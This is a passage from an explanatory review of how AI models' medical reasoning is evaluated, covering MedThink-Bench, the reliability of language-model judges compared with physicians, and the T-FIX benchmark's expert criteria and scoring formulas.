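and a model's overall score is its average over the 500 questions.

In this case, Llama's explanation also calls the white cell count "slightly elevated", but 8,900 is within the normal adult range of roughly 4,000 to 11,000. The formula counts only the steps found in the explanation, so this mistake doesn't lower the score. The experts' steps are questionable too, because doctors usually call hospital-acquired pneumonia early-onset only if it begins within about four days of admission, and this patient had been there for a week. A judge that follows the list will give a model a lower score for disagreeing with it, even where the list is wrong.

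### One judge, with and without the experts' steps

The experts graded the explanations of twelve models, and Zhou and colleagues compared their scores with those of three automatic graders:

- **A judge with the steps.** GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, read the question, the whole explanation and one expert step at a time. For each step it answered whether the explanation supported it.
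- **A judge without the steps.** The same model read the question, the correct answer and the explanation. It had to estimate how many steps the question required and then count how many of them the explanation contained.
- **Text similarity.** Five standard measures compared the wording of the explanation with the wording of the experts' steps. The simpler ones count shared words and phrases, and the others also give credit for words with similar meanings.

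| Grader | Average scores of the twelve models | Correlation with the experts' scores | Pairs of models in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 to 0.759 | | |
| Judge with the steps | 0.482 to 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 62 of 66 |
| Judge without the steps | 0.823 to 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 35 of 66 |
| Text similarity | differs by measure | −0.17 to 0.45 | 20 to 33 of 66 |

The correlation is 1 if two graders' scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no such relationship. The last column converts the paper's rank correlations, assuming no ties, into the number of model pairs that a judge put in the same order as the experts. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Random guessing would put about 33 of them in the experts' order, and the unaided judge did hardly better.

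The unaided judge's scores were also far too high. It gave Med42-70B, which the experts scored lowest, 0.823 instead of 0.453. A correlation alone would not reveal this kind of error, because a judge that added 0.2 to every expert score would still have a perfect correlation. The unaided judge's scores were also bunched together, with its best and worst models 0.084 apart, compared with 0.306 for the experts. One likely reason is that this judge sets its own standard after reading the explanation, and may mainly count the steps it has just read as necessary.

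BERTScore, a text-similarity measure that recognises similar meanings, gave its highest score to Med42-70B, which the experts had ranked last, and its lowest to HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, one of the three best models according to the language-model judge given the doctors' steps. Zhou and colleagues point out that models tend to repeat details from the question, which can make an explanation look right without sound reasoning.

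The experts' steps help only a judge that can apply them. Zhou and colleagues had ten models grade Llama-3.3-70B's explanations. The larger judges gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553. Three small ones, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave averages between 0.704 and 0.891, even though they had the same lists of steps. Rewording the instructions had much less effect, with five versions producing scores between 0.538 and 0.567.

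Even GPT-4o-mini made many individual mistakes. On average, the experts agreed with 85% of what it accepted, and it accepted 84% of what the experts accepted. In one case, it gave Qwen3-32B credit for a line of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had considered and later rejected. The judge wrongly accepted about as often as it wrongly rejected, so its mistakes largely cancelled out in the averages. It is therefore more reliable for ranking models over 500 questions than for deciding whether one explanation is sound.

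### The top-scoring reasoner got most answers wrong

The experts gave the medical model MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score, 0.759, but it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score and the highest accuracy, 69.2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning, because a model can reason well up to the last step, as Llama did with the pneumonia, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

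The scoring may explain part of the gap. It rewards a model for writing out steps and doesn't penalize errors, so a long explanation has an advantage over a short one that omits obvious steps. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness. A model may write down all three steps for the pneumonia and still have picked the bacterium for some other reason.

Memorised questions are a smaller problem. The researchers checked whether the models repeated answers almost word for word, and from this estimated that MedGemma-27B had seen 25.2% of the questions in training and Llama-3.3-70B had seen 11.8%. On 200 questions without signs of memorisation, both models' accuracy fell noticeably, but their reasoning scores stayed about the same. The experts had written the steps for this project, so no model could have learned them. Zhou and colleagues have since put the steps online, so later models may well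 train on them.

### The same ten people wrote the steps and graded the answers

The correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 mean less if the experts graded from the same list. The paper gives two accounts of how they graded. In one, each expert decided while grading how many steps the question required, then counted how many of these the explanation contained. In the other, the experts checked whether each annotated step was present.

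If the second account is right, the experts and the judge both matched texts to the same list. The correlation then shows that GPT-4o-mini can do this much as a doctor does, but it is no evidence that the list captures good medical reasoning. The unaided judge would also have been at a disadvantage because it did not have the list.

The first account only reduces the problem. According to the contributions statement in Zhou and colleagues' preprint, the same ten people wrote the steps and graded the models. A doctor who helped write the three steps for the pneumonia question would probably look for those three when grading. A better test would use doctors who had never seen the steps. The judge given the steps might agree less closely with these doctors, but it would probably still do better than the unaided judge, which barely distinguished between the twelve models.

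### What "1.4% of the time" leaves out

The preprint reports that human grading took 3,708.3 minutes and the judge 310.7, or 8.4% as long. The published paper says 1.4%. Both are correct, because they refer to different judges:

| Grader | Minutes per evaluated model | Share of the experts' time |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 9.0 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 1.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.8 | 2.0% |
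| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 310.7 | 8.4% |
| Experts | 3,708.3 | 100% |

The preprint gave a time only for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, the slowest of the three judges. GPT-4o-mini cost about 80 cents per evaluated model.

These grading times don't include the hours that physicians spent writing the steps. Neither version of the paper reports those hours, although the paper calls the work labour-intensive and says it limited the size of the collection. The experts took about 7.4 minutes to grade one explanation. If, hypothetically, two physicians each needed that long to write the steps for one question, the 500 lists would have taken about 124 hours, twice as long as grading one model by hand, and the judge would save time from the third model onwards. If each physician needed half an hour per question, the writing would have taken 500 hours, and the judge would save time from the ninth model onwards.

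Grading the twelve models in the study by hand took about 742 hours in total. Zhou and colleagues needed the experts' scores to show that the judge worked well. A team applying the method to another field would have to repeat at least part of that grading.

### Judges and doctors in other studies

Later studies disagree about how far to trust language-model judges. The task seems to explain much of the difference, with the best results coming from narrow tasks. At two Mayo Clinic sites, physicians sorted 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an automated assistant into four categories of correct and incorrect behaviour. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that the judge chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) tested a judge on a more open task, grading intake notes with detailed criteria, and reports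 correlations with physicians' scores between 0.664 and 0.862 on one of its datasets.

A language-model judge that agrees well with people on ordinary material can still be weak on faulty material. In one study covered by the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a chance-corrected agreement with people of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

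Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two less favourable results. Shi and colleagues had more than 400 physicians rate language models on real cases, and the physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

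Combining judges also failed in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). Specialists compared pairs of answers to real clinical questions, and language models made the same comparisons. The models generally ranked the same tool first as the specialists did, but they ranked the other tools differently and exaggerated the differences between them. The average correlation for a group of judges was −0.067, essentially no relationship.

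Clinicians can disagree with language-model judges even when the judges are unanimous. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with two clinicians on 50 responses. All four judges called 31 responses appropriate, but one clinician agreed on only 23 of those and the other on 26. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), however, which tests health assistants for patients, judges tended to be stricter than clinicians.

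### Doctors don't always agree either

Disagreement among doctors limits how often a language-model judge can agree with them. In HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations, physicians decide whether a model's response meets given criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a model and a physician.

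In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that physicians and language-model judges gave on five tasks. The physicians' scores came from earlier studies, and the judges were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Two scores counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point on a five-point scale, or by no more than 10% on the other scales.

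| What the physicians graded | Agreement between physicians | Agreement of the best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnoses of emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point scale | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

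The last column overstates how reliable the judges are, because it shows only the best judge for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the 19-point scale, GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%, although they had the same responses and criteria as Gemini. No judge was consistently harsh or lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients. Someone who validated a judge on one task could therefore be badly wrong about how it would do on another.

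Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement also makes some of the percentages less impressive. On the published cases, the physicians' average score was 88% of the maximum. A judge that gave every answer a 4 out of 5 would count as agreeing with every physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides some evidence that language-model judges can be closer to experts' verdicts than other doctors are. Panels of experts scored the models' work on hospital patients, and then a group of language-model judges and a second set of human panels scored it again. For reasoning, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with those of the first panels, compared with 0.31 for the second panels. The human figure is much less certain because the second panels scored only 30 cases, while the judges scored 300. The study also compared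 the judges with panels, so it doesn't show how an individual physician would have done.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Like the models it grades, a language-model judge can be right for the wrong reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared judges' and clinicians' verdicts on whether a chatbot's answers to patients were complete. An agreement rate would count every case where both called an answer incomplete as a success, but they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of those cases and had entirely different concerns in 30.2%.

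The judges' verdicts were also poor. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, a judge gave the complete one the better score 49% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. A clinic that wanted to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to review more than 90% of all answers by hand. More detailed criteria changed how strict the judges were but didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

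The criteria that doctors write can also reward something other than reasoning. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had an automatic judge score its responses. Given about the first 40 words, GPT-5 scored at least 80% of the maximum on all four cases graded on the 19-point scale, which gives points for evidence for and against each diagnosis. On difficult published cases, which are typically about 1,080 words long, its list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one 42% of the time, and its first choice was correct 12% of the time.

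The published cases were too recent for GPT-5 to have seen them in training, and the others weren't on the internet. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the model matches a patient's age and main symptoms to a typical picture of a disease, which is often enough for a good score. Doctors do this too, but they must also revise their first impression as results come in, and a single score at the end of a case doesn't test that. MedThink-Bench may have the same weakness, since two of the three pneumonia steps follow from the first few lines of the question.

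### Training a judge on a few graded cases

If a judge's standards differ from the doctors', one remedy is to train it on their scores. Buckley and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and called the result PrecepTron. They used 2 to 46 cases per task. Agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the published cases and from 46% to 61% on the 19-point scale, where the model trained on 93 graded responses to just two cases. On three of the five tasks, PrecepTron agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other. Putting five graded examples into the instructions, without any training, was much less reliable and lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

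The improvement wasn't uniform. On the emergency patients, PrecepTron agreed with physicians more often than the untrained model did, but its chance-corrected agreement was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.68.

Bokov and colleagues used ratings from six physicians to search for better instructions for their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, one criterion at a time, without changing its weights. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error for treatment plans fell from 0.89 to 0.50, but its error for the quality of the final conclusion stayed at 1.67. That is worse than always answering 1.5, which could never be off by more than 1.5. The error includes a penalty, apparently for verdicts without a usable score, and the rounding of the figures suggests that it is based on only about six physician ratings. The judge ranked its own reports second among those of eight models.

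A judge trained on a panel of physicians' grades also learns the panel's grading habits. Buckley and colleagues think this could be useful, because a hospital could train a judge on a few cases graded by its own doctors, or replace generalists' standards with specialists'. They also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new human grading. But the judge applied the original physicians' standards, so reproducing the findings didn't test whether those standards were right. In one of the published cases, PrecepTron gave full marks to a diagnosis that was at best borderline, and the researchers suspect it had learned to be lenient from the doctors who trained it.

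## Expert criteria written once and reused: the T-FIX benchmark

The physicians who built MedThink-Bench wrote a separate list of steps for each of its 500 questions, so the lists can't be reused for new questions. Havaldar and colleagues cite an even smaller study, in which seven physicians annotated 18 explanations about sepsis. For their own benchmark, T-FIX, they asked experts what matters in a task as a whole, such as predicting sepsis, and used a language model to apply those criteria, which it can do for any number of cases. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania and partner institutions, worked with ten experts on seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

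### Groups of pixels that a surgeon would recognise

T-FIX extends an earlier benchmark for explanations without words. A score for a single pixel means little to a surgeon, who thinks in organs. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, therefore scored groups of features, such as regions of a picture or sets of words, by how well they match something that experts use. Each feature gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIXScore is the average over all *d* features:

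FIXScore = (1/d) × Σᵢ (average match of the groups that contain feature i)

When experts have outlined the important structures, a group's match is its highest intersection over union with any outline. Suppose a picture has ten squares, and a surgeon marked squares 1 to 4 as liver and 5 to 7 as gallbladder. A method puts squares 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 10 in another. The first group matches the liver perfectly and scores 1. The second shares three of its six squares with the gallbladder and scores 0.5. The FIXScore is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7. A method that put the whole picture into one group would score 0.4, the share of the picture that the liver fills.

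On real images of gallbladder surgery, putting the whole image in one group scored highest, at 0.465. The best actual method scored 0.364. One organ, probably the liver, must fill almost half of the average image, which raises the single group's score under the formula.

Outlines are expensive, so for four of the six tasks the experts helped define a formula instead. For maps of the matter in the universe, a group scores well if it consists purely of voids (large, nearly empty regions) or purely of clusters (dense regions). The formula works on any number of maps, but it barely distinguished the methods. All but one scored between 0.548 and 0.559, and random groups scored 0.551.

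### From groups of pixels to claims

Text causes problems that groups of pixels don't. An explanation can repeat itself, mention things that aren't in the input, or spread one point over several sentences. T-FIX handles these problems in four steps, using a language model (GPT-5-mini in the main experiments) for the first three:

1. Split the explanation into claims that each state a single fact.
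2. Drop claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 23% of claims fail this check.
3. For each criterion, collect the remaining claims that relate to it, and score the group 1 (complete match), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
4. Give each claim the best score of any group it belongs to, and average over all the claims. Dropped claims and claims without a group count as 0.

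With *n* claims in the explanation, the formula is

T-FIX score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (best score among the groups that contain claim i)

The list for sepsis has nine criteria. They include an age of 65 or over, a lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L, and at least two signs from a standard checklist for inflammation, such as a temperature above 38°C or a heart rate above 90. Another is a high *shock index*, the heart rate divided by the systolic blood pressure. Suppose a model predicts sepsis and gives five reasons:

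| Claim | Related criteria and group scores | Claim's score |
|---|---|---|
| At 71, she is more susceptible to sepsis | Age (1) | 1 |
| Her temperature is 39.1°C | Inflammation (1) | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 112 | Inflammation (1), shock index (0.5) | 1 |
| Her lactate is a little high | Lactate (0.5) | 0.5 |
| She looks distressed | None, because her record doesn't mention it | 0 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.7. The temperature and the heart rate meet the inflammation criterion only together. If the model hadn't mentioned the heart rate, the temperature would have scored 0.5, and the overall score would have fallen to 2 / 4 = 0.5.

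T-FIX first scored every claim separately, but the experts objected that some criteria need several facts at once, so it now scores claims in groups. The researchers also dropped a scale with steps of 0.1 because nobody could say what separated a 0.4 from a 0.6.

Taking the best score, instead of the average that FIX uses, keeps a weaker match from lowering the heart rate's score. A heart rate without a blood pressure gives little information about the shock index, but that shouldn't count against it when it fully supports another criterion.

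Repetition may still raise the score. Havaldar and colleagues say that the first step merges restatements, but their printed instructions for that step require only that claims be atomic, self-contained and faithful to the text. A cardiac expert who reviewed the output found two nearly identical claims about heartbeat regularity. If the model in the sepsis example gave the patient's age twice and both claims were kept, its score would rise from 0.70 to 0.75.

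### A perfect score for one sentence

The T-FIX score is a kind of precision. It measures how many of the model's claims the experts would endorse, but not how many of the experts' criteria the model covered. If the model had written only that a patient of 71 is more susceptible to sepsis, it would have scored 1 without mentioning the fever, the heart rate or the lactate. A doctor would learn much more from the five-claim explanation, which scored 0.7.

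The MedThink-Bench score has the opposite weakness: a model can raise that score by writing more and the T-FIX score by writing less.

Averaging over all nine criteria would favor the longer explanation. It fully meets two and partly meets two more, so it would score 3 / 9 = 0.33, while the single sentence would score 1 / 9 = 0.11. But this isn't entirely fair either, because no honest explanation for a patient of 40 can meet the criterion on age. Somebody would have to decide which criteria apply to each patient.

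In the experiments, the models couldn't fully exploit the gap because the instructions specified three to five sentences. Havaldar and colleagues also used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the explanations for a whole task drew on the criteria. By this measure, the explanations used the criteria more evenly for politeness and emotion, which had high scores, than for gallbladder surgery and cardiac arrest. But Shannon entropy can reach higher values with longer lists, and the lists for politeness and emotion have 19 and 18 criteria, compared with 9 and 10 for the other two.

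The criteria also have a problem with absent symptoms. All nine sepsis criteria describe signs of danger, but half of the patients in the test were not at high risk. A good explanation for such a patient would say that the lactate is normal and the blood pressure stable. By the printed definitions, a claim that contradicts a criterion scores 0. In one published astronomy example, the judge gave no credit for noting that an object's brightness shows no clear periodicity, because this contradicts the criterion on periodic light curves. Yet the lack of a period is a good reason to rule out a pulsating star. Separate scores for patients with and without sepsis would show how much this affects the results.

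### Who wrote the criteria?

The seven lists contain 78 criteria in total. The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's o3, draft each list by searching the academic literature and proposing criteria with citations. They then asked the experts to remove wrong criteria, add missing ones and refine the list until it captured the knowledge of the field. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

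This may mean the drafts were good. Most of the sepsis list consists of published scores and thresholds that an intensive-care doctor would probably have named anyway. Some of the cardiac criteria contain caveats that look like a cardiologist added them, for instance that changes in one segment of the heartbeat are common but rarely lead to cardiac arrest.

It may also mean that the experts stayed close to what they were shown, an effect called *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 people who labelled the themes of quotations from community discussions. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions significantly changed people's labels and made them more confident, but not faster. Language models also scored better when the researchers graded them against labels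 that people had produced with this help. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, so specialists may be less easily swayed, though machine-written suggestions did mislead one of the three experts in DECODE.

The list for gallbladder surgery suggests that the review had gaps. One criterion is never to cut a duct or vessel before identifying it, and another covers when to convert to open surgery. Both are sound rules for an operation, but the model's task is to explain where it is safe to cut in a single picture. In interviews, the surgical experts said that one landmark on the list, a lymph node, isn't visible in every case.

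A reviewer can notice an unsuitable criterion more easily than a missing one. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-14B wrote criteria for grading answers to health questions. Its criteria were sensible but generic. By one measure of similarity, 56% of the criteria that physicians had written for the same questions had no counterpart in the model's list. That share fell to 41% when the model first saw physicians' criteria for similar questions. A model that searches the literature, as o3 did, should miss fewer. A second expert could check how many it misses by writing a list before seeing the draft.

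Havaldar and colleagues describe expert review of the drafted criteria as optional for anyone applying T-FIX to a new field. Without that review, the score would measure agreement with a language model's reading of the literature.

Even careful experts may be unable to write down everything they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues found in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) that explicit criteria don't always bring a model's judgments closer to an expert's, and that experts change their judgments over time. Examples may convey some of what the criteria leave out. *Xpertbench* (2026) gives its judge a response that experts have already scored, along with their reasons, and the T-FIX instructions also contain worked examples.

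### Thirty-five explanations and six annotators

Six annotators checked the pipeline's output for 35 explanations, five per task, with two annotators on each. The experts had trained these annotators, who were machine learning PhD students and had co-written the paper. A fully correct output counted as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5.

| Step | Accuracy | Chance-corrected agreement between annotators |
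|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 94.3% | 0.72 |
| Dropping and grouping claims | 87.1% | 0.40 |
| Scoring against the criteria | 92.3% | 0.41 |

The annotators agreed only moderately on the two steps that require judgment. This may be partly because they marked nearly everything correct, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. They also saw the pipeline's answers before giving their own, so anchoring may have raised the measured accuracy. The test would have been stronger if annotators had grouped and scored the claims themselves.

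In interviews, the experts reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and largely agreed with the scores, but Havaldar and colleagues don't give a rate of agreement. The disagreements were mostly about context. A psychologist objected when the judge treated "we" as a sign of solidarity, because in that sentence it referred to an institution. Doctors found claims about single symptoms that the judge should have considered together, and a definition that counted 30 as advanced age.

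The choice of judge can also change the results, a familiar problem with language-model judges in medicine. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of six models when GPT-5-mini was the judge, second with a small Gemini model and first with a small Qwen model. On the maps of the universe, all three judges ranked the two Claude models lowest, but the scores varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 0.742 from GPT-5-mini and 0.452 from the Gemini judge.

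### Six models from January 2026

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models, all of which now have successors, on about 100 cases per task. These are the average scores when the instructions simply asked for an answer and an explanation:

| Model | Matter maps | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion | Gallbladder surgery | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
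| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

No model was best at everything. The Gemini models led on sepsis and came last on cardiac arrest.

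The paper's text gives a range of 0.22 to 0.68 for medicine, but 10 of the 24 scores for gallbladder surgery are higher, up to 0.772 for Claude Opus 4.5 with step-by-step instructions. The low scores therefore come mainly from cardiac arrest and sepsis. Havaldar and colleagues think medicine is harder because it requires combining several signs safely. But the criteria also differ in strictness. Almost any remark about a comment's mood relates to the emotion criterion on whether the tone is pleasant or unpleasant, while most sepsis criteria set numerical thresholds. Jin and colleagues warn that FIX scores aren't comparable between tasks, and the same caution makes sense for T-FIX.

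The researchers also tried three more elaborate kinds of instructions. They conclude that none helps consistently, but their table shows that two of them usually lowered the score. Asking the model to question itself and asking it to break the task into smaller questions each did so in 36 of 42 comparisons with the plain instructions. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score 19 times and lowered it 23 times. Many of the differences are small. The first two may have lowered scores because the models had to describe their doubts and questions in the explanation, and such sentences match no criterion. If so, models lose points for showing their uncertainty.

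### Good reasons for wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues found little evidence that models reason more like experts when they get the answer right. For most combinations of task and instructions, the correlation between accuracy and the T-FIX score was weak or not statistically significant. With 100 cases, they had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20, so a weak correlation may exist.

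Accuracy and explanation scores can differ widely, as in the supernova task, where the model receives a plot of an object's brightness over time and has to choose among 14 types of object. With the plain instructions, GPT-5-mini chose correctly only 19.1% of the time, yet its explanations scored 0.891. The explanations of its wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.86, even if every explanation of a correct answer scored 1.

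This can happen because a claim may be true and relevant without favouring the model's answer. Many exploding stars brighten quickly and fade slowly, so a model can cite that pattern for the wrong type and still match a criterion. In the interviews, an astrophysicist objected to the judge giving full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supported one particular type of supernova, because many short-lived objects fade like that.

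For cardiac arrest, the way patients were labeled may contribute to the weak link. A patient was labeled "yes" if at least three of four vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen level, left their normal range within two minutes. That is a warning of serious deterioration, but the criteria describe cardiac arrest itself, so a cardiologist's reasons for expecting an arrest might not predict this label well.

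For sepsis, one of the criteria overlaps with the label. One condition for the label was that doctors had taken a blood culture or given antibiotics for at least two hours, and the criterion rewards a model for using such orders when they appear early in the visit. The experts had reason to include it, because the orders show that a doctor suspects a serious infection. But a model that relies on them partly repeats what the doctor already suspects, so it is less useful as a warning.

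Like any comparison with experts' views, the T-FIX score measures an explanation's plausibility. It can't be used to tell whether the model relied on the evidence it cites. For example, a model could cite the patient's lactate after basing its prediction on the antibiotics.

### 78 criteria or 48,562

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, has separate criteria for each case, so a new conversation needs new criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or almost ten per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries. T-FIX needed ten experts for 78 criteria, which can score any new explanation for its seven tasks. Most of the criteria only needed the experts' approval. The experts also commented on several versions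 of the instructions and reviewed scored examples. Model use for the whole experiment, which covered about 16,800 explanations, then cost roughly $1,500, or nine cents per explanation.

HealthBench's criteria take more work to write, but they are more detailed. In one conversation, which Dhole reproduces, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wrote 14 criteria for the reply. Nine add between 7 and 10 points each, 75 in total, for advice such as arranging transport with the staff. The other five each subtract 10 points for mistakes such as recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The score is the net points divided by 75. A reply that earned 38 points for good advice but lost 10 for recommending the manoeuvres would score 28 / 75 = 0.37.

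In T-FIX, by contrast, all criteria count equally, and a dangerous claim scores 0, the same as an irrelevant one. No general list for childbirth would be likely to mention the missing surgery unit either. (HealthBench grades the advice itself, while T-FIX grades the reasons for a prediction, so the two aren't interchangeable.)

Dhole tested how much the detail helps by having language-model judges tell a physician's reply from a bad one. The judges were more accurate with the criteria for that question than with 37 criteria shared between many questions, and least accurate with none. Good and bad replies often met the same shared criteria, which produced ties. The test probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria, because a language model wrote the bad replies to fit the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Specific criteria make such replies easy to detect, but might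 help less when a reply contains a subtle medical error.

Researchers can also write detailed criteria first and generalise them afterwards. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) took the HealthBench criteria for one kind of task, working with health data, and grouped them by meaning. For example, a criterion against inventing laboratory results and another about preserving a patient's details both became "stay faithful to the evidence". Experts helped refine the groups into 29 reusable criteria. Models trained with these did about as well on the physicians' original criteria as models trained with the originals. The 29 criteria still depend on the physicians' earlier work, but they came from thousands of judgments about particular cases instead of a literature search.

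Not every criterion applies to every conversation, so Yang and colleagues had a language model select the relevant ones. GPT-5 scored 0.597 on the physicians' criteria when its instructions included only those, and 0.486 when they included all 29. T-FIX could use a similar step to identify which criteria a good explanation for a given patient should cover, and deduct points when a model leaves them out.
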